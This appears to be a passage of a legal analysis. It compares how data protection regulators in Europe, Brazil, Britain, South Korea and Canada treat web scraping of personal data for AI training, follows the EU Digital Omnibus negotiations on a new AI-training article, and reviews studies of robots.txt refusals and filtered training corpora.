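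In guidance of 1 May 2024, the AP told private organisations that scraping personal data was almost always illegal. It allowed for private hobby projects and narrow searches, such as a company collecting news about itself. The main obstacle was the first step of the test, because the AP held that a purely commercial interest could not be legitimate.

The CJEU rejected that view five months later in the case of the Dutch tennis association, which the AP had fined. A developer in the Netherlands can now pass step one with a lawful commercial interest, which removes the main basis for the near-total ban. The AP can still refuse at either of the other two steps, but only after examining the particular crawl. The refusal in Clearview's case does not depend on the old reading, because the balancing test and Article 9 would still count against the company even if selling face searches were a legitimate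 interest.

### Brazil's order against Meta

Brazilian law includes legitimate interest as a legal basis, but not for sensitive data. On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed the company to train generative AI on users' data, and set a daily fine of 50,000 reais for non-compliance. The ANPD's preliminary view was that legitimate interest could not cover the sensitive data in users' posts, and that Meta had told users too little, made it too hard to object, and failed to protect children and teenagers.

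The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August 2024 after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and exclude accounts of people under 18. Meta's pause in Ireland ended in much the same way. The ANPD carried out the balancing step and relied on safeguards to resolve it. Its concern about sensitive data was harder to address, because a simpler form does not remove information about people's illnesses from the remaining posts.

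### Britain and the need to scrape

Britain kept the text of the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on scraping in January 2024 and published the outcome on 12 December 2024 (A&O Shearman, *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*). The ICO kept its view that legitimate interest is the only basis available for training on scraped data, but changed its mind about necessity.

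The ICO initially assumed that most generative AI training needs scraped data. According to its *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, respondents from the creative industries then gave it evidence of other methods, such as publishers who collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. The ICO now expects developers to explain why they cannot use a different source. This adds to a developer's burden, because it has to compare its crawl with data it could buy as well as with a narrower crawl. A developer might answer that licensed text contains little everyday conversation.

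The ICO is also sceptical at the balancing step. It does not accept that innovation is automatically beneficial, and it wants evidence of the benefits developers claim. It also asks developers to count financial harm, for example to a fashion model who loses work to a digital copy of herself. It found that many developers do not meet even their basic duty to inform people under Article 14, and those whose secrecy keeps people from using their rights will struggle to pass the balancing test. The consultation produced many ideas for technical safeguards but too little verifiable evidence to judge whether they work. Licence terms on downloadable models count only if they contain data protection requirements and the developer ensures that users follow them.

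The ICO is stricter than the EDPB on sensitive data in one way and more lenient in another. Like the CJEU, it holds that a developer's intentions do not decide whether data falls under Article 9, and it has not offered developers relief by comparing them to search engines, as the EDPB has. But it makes an exception for inferences that nobody intends to draw. A list of helpers at a parish fair would be ordinary data in Britain unless the developer wanted to infer their religion, while the CJEU's broad reading could make it sensitive in the EU.

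### What Britain's 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a legal basis to British law called recognised legitimate interests, which requires no balancing test. *The new recognised legitimate interests lawful basis*, by Bartley and Dhoot, lists the five interests that qualify: disclosure for public tasks, national security and defence, emergencies, crime, and safeguarding. None covers training a commercial chatbot. Ministers can add to the list by regulation, after considering the effect on people's rights and on children, but a company's product would fit badly among these public purposes.

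The changes to the rules on research matter more for AI, though not much for scrapers. Most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 (RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update*). Scientific research now expressly includes commercial projects and technological development. Companies can also rely on a person's original consent for later research that they hadn't specified when they obtained it. According to Cooley's *The Data (Use and Access) Bill*, this should help with AI model training, but scrapers have no original consent to rely on. Companies that reuse data for research also no longer have to send people privacy notices if doing so would take disproportionate effort, provided they publish a notice and protect people in other ways (Mondaq's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*). Scrapers could already use a similar exception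 in Article 14, so this change mainly helps companies that collected the data from people themselves.

The ICO's position on scraping appeared unchanged at the end of May (EM Law, 2026). In March the ICO had promised further policy positions "in the coming months" and said it had commissioned research into the harms of training foundation models (*AI and biometrics strategy update*, 2026). It must also write a statutory code of practice on AI, which in May was still among its plans for 2026/27 (ICO, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that foundation model development is one of the ICO's three priority areas, which makes the ICO more likely to investigate without waiting for complaints.

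### France and its list of measures

France's regulator, the CNIL, does not consider scraping prohibited in itself but requires a case-by-case analysis. According to *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), the English version of its guidance on scraping, the CNIL has refused to let public authorities scrape the web to look for offences without a specific law, but it has accepted searches for leaked information under strict safeguards. It would also like lawmakers to write rules specifically for scraping.

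For now, a developer can rely on legitimate interest if it takes the mandatory measures the CNIL published in June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells, the developer must set precise criteria before the crawl, filter out data it does not need or exclude the sites that hold it, delete any unneeded data it still collects, and avoid sites that refuse scrapers through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA. The EDPB's draft moved to the same position on robots.txt a year later.

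The CNIL has acknowledged the weakness of this measure. *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs*, a dossier its research laboratory published in June 2026, describes the methods for refusing scrapers as fallible and unsuited to personal data. The two positions are compatible, since a crawler can obey every refusal and still collect Anna's post.

The CNIL considers everything beyond the mandatory measures in the balancing test. It judges people's expectations by much the same factors as the EDPB (Mondaq's *Web Scraping for AI Training in France*). Anonymisation, synthetic data and an opt-out before training can offset some of the remaining risk (Inside Privacy's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on Legitimate Interest as a Legal Basis*). The French approach is more predictable for developers than the British one because they know the minimum requirements in advance, whereas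 the ICO may ask them to prove that no publisher could have sold them a substitute for the scraped data.

### South Korea's guidance

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission published guidance in July 2024 on using publicly available personal data to develop AI. The commission also accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis and considers purpose, necessity and balance.

The third step is formally harder for companies to pass in South Korea than in Europe. Under the GDPR an even balance favours the company, but Korean law requires the company's interest to be clearly superior to the person's rights, so an even balance favours Anna. The Korean guidance softens this in practice by letting companies choose which safeguards to combine, such as checking their sources, removing identifiers and filtering outputs. It sets no requirements as firm as the CNIL's mandatory list.

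### Canada: one investigation, opposite answers

Canada's private-sector privacy laws have no legitimate interest basis. A company needs a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate and, with some exceptions, consent. The federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta privacy commissioners jointly investigated OpenAI for almost three years and published their findings on 6 May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began.

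The four regulators accepted OpenAI's purpose but found its scraping overbroad, which corresponds to failing the necessity step. OpenAI confirmed that it had not screened out social media, sites aimed at children or sites with information about other vulnerable groups. It called the personal data it collected incidental, but the regulators disagreed because there was so much of it. OpenAI had since built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers of private individuals before training, which the regulators took as proof that a less intrusive method would have been available for the older models at a comparable cost (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada). But a tool that works now does not show what a developer could have built in 2022. The regulators' point about children's sites is stronger, because leaving them out needed no new technology.

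OpenAI argued that people who leave information on open web pages give implied consent. It cited a 2025 ruling in Clearview's dispute with Alberta's regulator, in which the court held that people who post without using privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators answered that ChatGPT was unfamiliar at the time and created new text, while search engines led people to existing pages. They saw no obvious connection between taking part in a forum discussion and training a model for a company the writer had never dealt with. They also noted that some people did not know others had written about them. On this reasoning, OpenAI had no consent from Anna or Piotr, and its argument for implied consent was weaker in Piotr's case.

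The regulators disagreed about future models. The federal commissioner decided that implied consent could now be enough, citing the masking tool, OpenAI's promise to explain its practices better, and the public's greater familiarity with AI. The commissioner accepted that the training data would still include information about some private individuals, including things others had posted about them. OpenAI reported that its tool, after some fine-tuning, caught 98–99% of the personal information in a public benchmark. Because OpenAI had refused to let the regulators examine its systems, the commissioner relied on the company's own tests.

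British Columbia and Alberta could not reach the same conclusion, because their laws recognise consent without express agreement in fewer cases. A person must have voluntarily given the information to the organisation for that purpose, or have received a notice and a reasonable chance to decline. Anna gave her post to a cycling forum, not to OpenAI for training. Both regulators left their complaints unresolved and declined to rule on later models. Quebec's regulator accepted the purpose but left the consent issue open, because OpenAI had not documented how it had informed people or obtained their consent where the law required it.

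The Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa argues that the federal commissioner makes implied consent "do the work of 'legitimate interests'" (Scassa (2026), in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*). She is right, because safeguards, public familiarity and commercial need are factors for a balancing test, and none of them shows that Piotr agreed to anything. She also notes that the GDPR attaches explicit protections to legitimate interest. She mainly criticises the law, which an earlier federal bill would have changed by adding a legitimate interest exception to consent. Quebec's law is the only one of the four that lawmakers have recently reformed, and it was the least favourable to OpenAI, so reform would not necessarily help developers.

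OpenAI lost no current product over the finding of unlawful training, because it had already retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met its commitments, the last of which was due in early November 2026 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*).

The table lists the answers roughly from the strictest to the most permissive.

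| Authority | Basis accepted | Key conditions or reasons | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch AP, on Clearview | None | Scraped faces to identify people, using biometric data | May 2024 |
| British Columbia and Alberta, on OpenAI | None for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | People must provide data for that purpose, or get notice and a chance to decline | May 2026 |
| Quebec, on OpenAI | None established | Company must document notice and, where required, consent | May 2026 |
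| Dutch AP, on scraping | Legitimate interest, in rare cases | Rejected purely commercial interests until the CJEU overruled it in October 2024 | May 2024 |
| Brazil's ANPD, on Meta | Legitimate interest, but not for sensitive data | Notices, simpler objection form, no accounts of under-18s | August 2024 |
| Britain's ICO | Legitimate interest | Evidence that other sources will not do; real transparency | December 2024 |
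| France's CNIL | Legitimate interest | Criteria set in advance, filtering, deletion, respect for sites that refuse scrapers | June 2025 |
| South Korea's regulator | Legitimate interest | Company's interest clearly superior; choice of safeguards | July 2024 |
| Canada's federal commissioner, on OpenAI | Implied consent, for future models | Masking of identifiers, better notices, quarterly reports | May 2026 |

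## The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

The GDPR does not mention AI, so regulators and judges have had to apply rules written for other purposes to model training. The European Commission proposed to change that in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. According to Cornelißen, the part that postpones duties under the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. The part that amends the GDPR is still a proposal, and its article on AI training was removed and later restored.

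### What the Commission proposed

The Commission wanted to add an Article 88c to the GDPR. It would have let controllers process personal data for legitimate interests, "where appropriate", if they needed the data to develop or operate an AI system or model. They could not have done so if another law expressly required consent, or if the data subject's interests or rights overrode the controller's, particularly if the data subject was a child. Developers would also have had to minimise data when choosing sources and training the model, prevent the disclosure of data the model retained, offer "enhanced transparency" and give people an "unconditional right to object".

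The proposal would have changed little for the chatbot company that scraped the cycling forum. It can already name a commercial interest, and it would still have had to pass the other two steps of the test. The clearest change would have favoured Anna Kowalska, who could have objected without giving the reasons that Article 21 requires. But as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out, a right to object becomes largely theoretical after training, and Article 88c did not require developers to wait for objections before training.

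The Commission's other proposed change, which matters more to scrapers, is a new Article 9(2)(k) that would create an exception for AI to the ban on processing special category data. A company relying on it would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found in its dataset or model. If removal took "disproportionate effort", the company would at least have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

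The company currently has no written exception for Tomasz's sentence about Piotr Nowak's multiple sclerosis. It relies on the EDPB's comparison with search engines, drawn from *GC and Others*, which a court might reject. The new exception would give the company a basis in legislation, so it would no longer have to show that it resembles a search engine. The company could also answer the CJEU's statement that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the ban, because that statement applies only where no exception covers the item. Piotr would get roughly the protection that the EDPB's draft guidelines already describe.

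### Out in spring, back in autumn

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) responded in February 2026 with Joint Opinion 2/2026. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026), they assessed whether the proposal would simplify compliance, improve legal certainty and protect fundamental rights. Both bodies opposed the proposed new definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying it would "significantly narrow the concept". The conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* list a request to clarify the scope of the exception for leftover sensitive data, which is milder than a call to drop it. The EDPB had already accepted in its 2024 opinion that developers could rely on legitimate interest, so Article 88c was not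 needed to allow this.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, then cut the proposal back in stages. Their first compromise, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dates from 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this text because it appeared to drop several far-reaching changes, including the new definition. The AI article was still in the proposal in March, when EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* criticised it.

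In the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) of 15 April, the member states rejected Article 88c. Developers could still rely on Article 6(1)(f), and the rejection was not definitive, contrary to Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The third compromise, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, kept the idea only in a recital, which can guide interpretation but does not bind like an article. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, saw the Council at this stage as defending the GDPR's core protections but warned that this might change when Ireland took over the Council's presidency on 1 July.

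The governments were due to agree a common position at the end of June, but eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech industry association AAVIT, lists the others as the Czech Republic, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria. AAVIT and DIGITALEUROPE, the European technology industry's association, welcomed the delay. The delay left the proposal unresolved for the new presidency.

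On 21 September noyb's *AI* (2026) published a leaked Irish draft that restored the article as number 88bis. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European education unions' federation ETUCE, criticised the draft for omitting the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and objection. The presidency later added a reference to the right to object under Article 21, which some governments had lobbied for, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The member states adopted the result as their negotiating mandate on 21 October.

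Critics blame Ireland for the article's return. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reports that two companies, probably Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of Irish corporate tax in 2024, and that more than 50 academics had asked Ireland to step aside from digital and tax matters during its presidency. The presidency replied that it was seeking agreement while upholding privacy. Barry Colfer of the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin said Ireland's position reflects a division of views across the EU. The votes partly support Colfer, because a presidency can put an article back into a draft but needs a qualified majority of governments to keep it there.

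### What the Council agreed

Cornelißen describes Article 88bis as allowing companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all such processing, whatever its legal basis. The exception for sensitive data covers only data that is incidental and residual in the training set. A company must delete any such data it finds or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

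| | Present law | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for AI training | Legitimate interest, as regulators interpret Article 6(1)(f) | Article 88c names legitimate interest | Article 88bis names legitimate interest |
| Balancing step | Required | Repeated in Article 88c, with a mention of children | Applies through the reference to Article 6(1)(f) |
| Objection | Needs reasons; the company can refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | Article 21, as now |
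| Leftover sensitive data | No written exception; the EDPB relies on *GC and Others* | Exception; delete unless the effort is disproportionate | Exception for incidental and residual data; delete unless technically impossible |
| Pseudonymised data | May not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone | Narrower definition of personal data | Same definition; new Article 25a on pseudonymisation |

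The Council's version would protect Anna less than the Commission's, because she would again have to give reasons for her objection. It may protect Piotr more, however. A developer can nearly always argue that removing one sentence from a trained model takes disproportionate effort, but removal is rarely impossible, since the developer could retrain the model without that sentence. Taken literally, the Council's condition could therefore require a very expensive retraining to remove a single diagnosis. A court would probably soften that result, and the negotiators may do so first.

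Article 25a resembles the CJEU's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* that the same pseudonymised data can be personal for one holder and not for another. A developer might therefore buy a forum dataset with placeholders instead of names and argue that the GDPR does not apply to it. The argument looks weak for text from public pages, because anyone can find the original thread by searching for a distinctive sentence.

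### Does the company's interest automatically prevail?

In its second statement titled *AI* (2026), published on 23 October, noyb says the approved text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, because it presumes that the company has an overriding interest. In the same statement, noyb's founder, Max Schrems, says slightly more cautiously that AI companies' profits would "typically" prevail over privacy. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reported a similar warning from Schrems a month earlier.

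The drafting history gives noyb its best argument. The Commission's version of Article 88c let the data subject's interests override the company's, and ETUCE's complaint about the leaked draft indicates that the Irish presidency removed the part about children. A court could infer that lawmakers wanted a different result. It could also question why lawmakers would add Article 88bis if it changed nothing.

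The wording still favours the reading that the balancing test survives. Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), and Cornelißen concludes that the test remains because it is part of that provision. Lawmakers can remove the test explicitly, as Britain did in 2025 for a separate list of interests. The Council's announcement, as quoted by White, describes the change as "clarifications on the lawful ground". Even ETUCE, which wants governments to reject the article, accepts that the test's protection for children formally remains. A clarification also has some use, since the Dutch regulator was still denying in 2024 that a purely commercial interest could qualify.

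Under the proposal, the company would still have to show that it needs Anna's post, and Piotr could still argue that his interests outweigh the company's. The text does not support noyb's claim that AI training would automatically be lawful.

EDRi and ETUCE make a more modest claim that is harder to dismiss. EDRi fears a presumption that large-scale data reuse is acceptable. ETUCE fears that courts will presume AI processing is of great value to society and so tilt the balance against students and staff. The Cologne judges had already counted the aims of the AI Act in Meta's favour, and judges would probably give more weight to an article in the GDPR itself than to the general aims of another law.

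One precedent suggests a weaker effect. Although Recital 47 mentions direct marketing, the Dutch tennis association still had to meet the necessity and balancing tests. But a recital carries less weight than an article. Article 88bis would probably matter most in close cases, such as a filtered crawl with an opt-out, and would be unlikely to justify a crawl without safeguards.

Any such advantage would extend far beyond training, because the article also covers operating an AI system, a term the AI Act defines broadly. Schrems warns that the article would apply to any project with some "AI" component. Ströbele Romero reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected in the Council that it breaks with the GDPR's technological neutrality. If the article tilts the balancing test in favour of AI, a bank could find it easier to justify profiling its customers with machine learning than with a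 spreadsheet, although the customers' interests are the same either way.

noyb also dismisses the Council's references to Articles 21 and 24 because both would apply without them. That is true of Article 24, which requires every controller to take technical and organisational measures. It is also true of Article 21 for anyone who relies on legitimate interest, including nearly every scraper. A company that relied on a contract with its users would face something new, because Article 21 does not currently cover that basis. Anna and Piotr have no such contract, so they would gain nothing.

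### Arguments over the change

Supporters mainly want legal certainty. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* says the clarification may not be essential, but that an explicit article would give companies more certainty than the recital in the Council's earlier text. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the competition and regulation blog Truth on the Market, criticises the May text for moving most of the reforms into recitals and EDPB guidance. It objects that the body overseeing enforcement would, in practice, also write the rules.

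This is a fair criticism of the May text, but Article 88bis does little to answer it. Developers struggle to know which safeguards are enough, and the article does not list them. They would still turn to the EDPB's guidelines, and the Council also wants the EDPB to explain pseudonymisation and anonymisation. ztfr.eu wrote that the Commission's version "clarifies, but it does not transform". The lawyer Lokke Moerel of Morrison & Foerster, whom White quotes, thought that version would "create more issues" than it simplified. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that most of the Commission's changes would work against its own aims, because businesses invest where they can rely on the rules.

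The education unions mainly fear that companies selling software to schools will train AI models on pupils' records. Article 88bis would make this somewhat easier to justify, but other obstacles would remain. A company that handles records only on a school's instructions would become a controller itself if it decided to use them for its own model. The GDPR also restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. ETUCE has a stronger argument when it says that countries interpret and supervise these rules differently.

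A survey by Ireland's Compliance Institute suggests that unease about the proposal extends beyond campaigners. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in financial services opposed it, 20% supported it and 16% expected no effect on privacy. The sample is small and comes from one sector in one country. Kitson also describes legitimate interest as replacing consent, although developers can already train without consent, so the respondents may have been rejecting current practice as much as the change.

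### How the governments voted

noyb wrote that the Council approved the text "with the support of Germany". According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. The second account is the one to follow on the vote, because it reports the German government's reasons. Germany had wanted an impact assessment of the new cookie rules and objected to a four-month ban on asking users again after they accept or refuse cookies. Cornelißen adds that it thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

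noyb is right about Germany's view of AI training, though. Its September statement links to a German proposal to loosen the rules for AI companies. In comments from March, published in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Germany also asked for small and medium-sized companies, low-risk processing and some non-commercial activities to be exempt from the GDPR. It stopped a vote in late September to press a similar idea, Ströbele Romero reports. So Germany supported a looser rule on AI and rejected the package for other reasons.

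Of the three governments that voted against, only Estonia is known to have objected to the AI article. Bulgaria and Latvia shared its objection but did not vote against the package. Spain did not vote against it either, although it wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data and to anonymise it. Denmark wanted more deregulation, and told the Council of the EU that it would have preferred "a stronger simplification mandate". The vote is a poor measure of support for Article 88bis because each government was judging a package that also covered cookies and security incident reporting.

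### Who would gain

noyb says that the change mainly benefits the largest companies, because most European firms have neither as much data nor as much capital. It offers no figures, so the claim has to rest on how the rules would work for different companies.

A platform's legitimate interest argument for training on its own users' posts is weakest on necessity and on old posts. Weighting the balancing test in the platform's favor would help with old posts, which are also the data noyb worries about most. It would help less with necessity, which is a separate step. The Digital Markets Act's limits on combining data would still apply.

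Scrapers would gain more than platforms from the exception for sensitive data, because the existing exceptions are poorly suited to crawling and the EDPB's guidelines are still a draft. Platforms would also benefit, although the Cologne court has already accepted Meta's position on such data, at least provisionally. Scrapers would also benefit from the Council's removal of the unconditional right to object, because they have the most difficulty matching an objector with the data.

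A company that does both, such as Meta or Google, would benefit in both ways. That supports noyb's conclusion, but noyb argued in 2025 that Meta's rivals had built better models without social media data. If so, old posts are worth less for training than noyb now implies, and European developers without a social network could benefit from clearer rules on scraping. The advantage for companies with large stores of user data is plausible but unproven.

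Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative and one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, supports the change because she believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. She would prefer European data to stay with European firms, or at least to make American firms pay for it through a trade deal, Ströbele Romero reports. The reported wording of Article 88bis would do neither, because developers from any country could use the same legal basis.

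### Parliament's turn

Parliament decides on the proposal on an equal footing with the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Salla shares responsibility for the proposal with Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat who told an event in September that she accepts no compromises on data protection. They presented a first draft report on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). MLex reported in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* that the draft would strengthen privacy protections and undo some of the measures meant to ease compliance.

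Other members have since tabled more than 1,500 amendments. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that favours strong privacy rules, counts 248 amendments from Salla's group, the European People's Party, as weakening protection and 24 as strengthening it. For Kaljurand's group the figures are 25 and 37. These are the site's own judgements and cover the whole GDPR part of the package, so they show where the groups lean but don't predict a vote on AI training. The European People's Party is the largest group in Parliament, so the July draft is unlikely to remain unchanged.

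As of early December 2026, the October mandate was the latest formal step. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiations with the Council. An agreement would probably come too late to settle disputes over earlier training, such as the DPC's inquiry into X, because a new legal basis would normally cover only processing after it comes into force.

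## What the rules take out of the training data

Most of the safeguards that help a developer pass the three-step test change the text its model learns from. Developers measure that text in tokens, and the largest models train on more than ten trillion. Some safeguards remove a lot of text that isn't about anyone in particular, while others remove only the small amount that matters to Anna Kowalska.

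### Dropping whole sites

The EDPB wants developers to leave out sites that consist mostly of personal data the developers do not need. On a help page, OpenAI says it filters out sites that aggregate personal information, along with spam, hate speech and adult content. It does not say how much text this removes. A people-search site is easy to exclude because a chatbot would learn little from it besides names and addresses. The cycling forum is harder, since excluding it to protect Anna and Piotr would also remove years of advice about saddles.

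Dropping a site does not remove copies of its text from other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) searched a public dataset for long passages identical to New York Times text, before and after removing every site that refused AI crawlers. The share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches came from republished articles. If another site has archived the cycling forum, Anna's post could likewise stay in the training data after the forum is removed.

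### Obeying robots.txt

How much text a developer loses by respecting robots.txt files depends on the date and on which sites one counts.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, using archived copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a site's text as restricted if the site fully refused at least one of a list of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives. In mid-2023 about 1% of the tokens were restricted. Refusals rose steeply after OpenAI introduced GPTBot, the crawler that collects its training data.

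Later studies counted sites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited sites worldwide. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) uses a crawl of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites, plus a random sample of all registered Slovak domains.

| Study | Date | What it counted | Share refusing |
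|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens in three whole datasets | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from the datasets' largest sources | 20–33% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Summer 2025 | Million most visited sites, GPTBot only | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Summer 2025 | Thousand most visited sites, GPTBot only | 25.2% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | Sites in five countries | 0.7% (Germany) to 3.8% (Czech Republic) |
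| Lawenda | October 2026 | Random sample of Slovak sites | 4.3% |

Popularity explains most of the spread in refusal rates. In the five countries, sites on a list of popular domains refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Big sites supply a large part of the text, so a count of sites understates the loss in tokens. The national lists also undercount refusals because they come from the Common Crawl archive, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In Slovakia, this hid about a third of the refusals.

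Only about 2% of the listed Polish sites refuse AI training, so an ordinary old forum like Anna's probably does not. A refusal may also be a platform's default rather than a choice made by anyone on the site. Lawenda found that Shoptet, a Czech platform for online shops, writes a refusal into each shop's files unless the shop changes the setting. That default accounts for 78% of the Czech refusals and 70% of the Slovak ones. Where owners have to switch a refusal on themselves, at most 2.1% do. The people whose personal data is on a page can have even less say, because the platform decides for the shopkeeper, whose page may carry reviews by customers who know nothing about the setting.

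#### Which text goes

Refusals remove proportionally more text from reliable news sites than from unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, against 3.7% of those with a low rating. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar gap in May 2025, when 60.0% of 3,369 reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of 710 misinformation sites. In FineWeb, a large English dataset drawn from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025.

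The EDPB's draft recommends scraping reliable, well-maintained sources to keep personal data accurate, but it also tells developers to skip sites that refuse scraping, and reliable news sites refuse most often. The remaining data is more likely to contain false statements about people. Developers could avoid this conflict by paying for news archives, but only the richer companies can do that on a large scale.

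#### Terms of service and old archives

The loss would be much greater if developers also had to obey sites' written terms. Longpre and colleagues found that sites supplying 45% of the tokens in C4, one of the three datasets, restricted crawling in their terms, and noted that most crawlers ignore such terms. The EDPB's discussion of data minimisation refers to sites that oppose scraping by technical means, so terms alone probably do not require a developer to stay away. The terms still affect what users can expect. Lawenda found opt-outs in the terms of fewer than 0.1% of sites, but counted only clauses about AI training or text and data mining, and counted by site rather than by token.

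Common Crawl follows each site's robots.txt file as it stands on the day it visits, so its archive keeps pages from sites that refused later. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a set of images and captions built from Common Crawl, and found Common Crawl's crawler named in the robots.txt files of 353,000 source sites. The researchers suspect that owners added these entries after the archive had copied their pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled popular sites in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated educational, and found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. A developer that checks only the robots.txt rules in force on the date of the crawl would keep all of that text.

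Finally, a crawler's operator can ignore robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it, while *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites a finding that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter instructions. Both findings can be true, since many other companies run crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026) adds that a site cannot use the file to confirm that a crawler identifying itself as GPTBot is GPTBot.

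### What a model loses when developers obey

Fan and colleagues ran the kind of comparison needed for the necessity step of the test. They removed the 8% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu that came from sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025. Then they trained two small models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset, using 100 billion tokens for each model.

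Across ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the filtered model 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, which made up about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%. They think republished articles and other sources made up for the missing news. The differences are within the noise, since the filtered model scored five points higher on one test and removing text is unlikely to have caused that.

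The filtered model did worse on facts that come from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead it. Medicine showed the clearest loss. The researchers continued training a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text, producing one version with the medical sites that refuse crawlers and one without. The version with those sites scored 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, and the version without them scored 61.4%. On a mixed test of public health and science, the scores were 46.9% and 44.5%.

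A developer of a general chatbot would therefore struggle to show that it needs text from sites that refuse, while a developer of a medical assistant has a somewhat better argument. But the models tested were small, and the researchers leave open whether the results hold for large ones. Refusals have also become more common since January 2025. The experiment also concerned whole sites, and most of their text is not about private individuals, so it does not show what a model would lose if it were trained without personal data.

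### Apertus

The fullest public example of a filtered corpus is the training data for Apertus, a pair of language models released in September 2025 by two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the data in *Apertus* and publish the code that prepares it. Their advisers included David Rosenthal of the law firm VISCHER. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. At its release, it was among the best fully open models on multilingual tests.

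The team ranked domains by how much text they supplied and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. In January 2025, it fetched each site's robots.txt file. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked text from every crawl back to 2013. If the file was unavailable, the team kept the text. The deletions removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

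#### Names and identifiers

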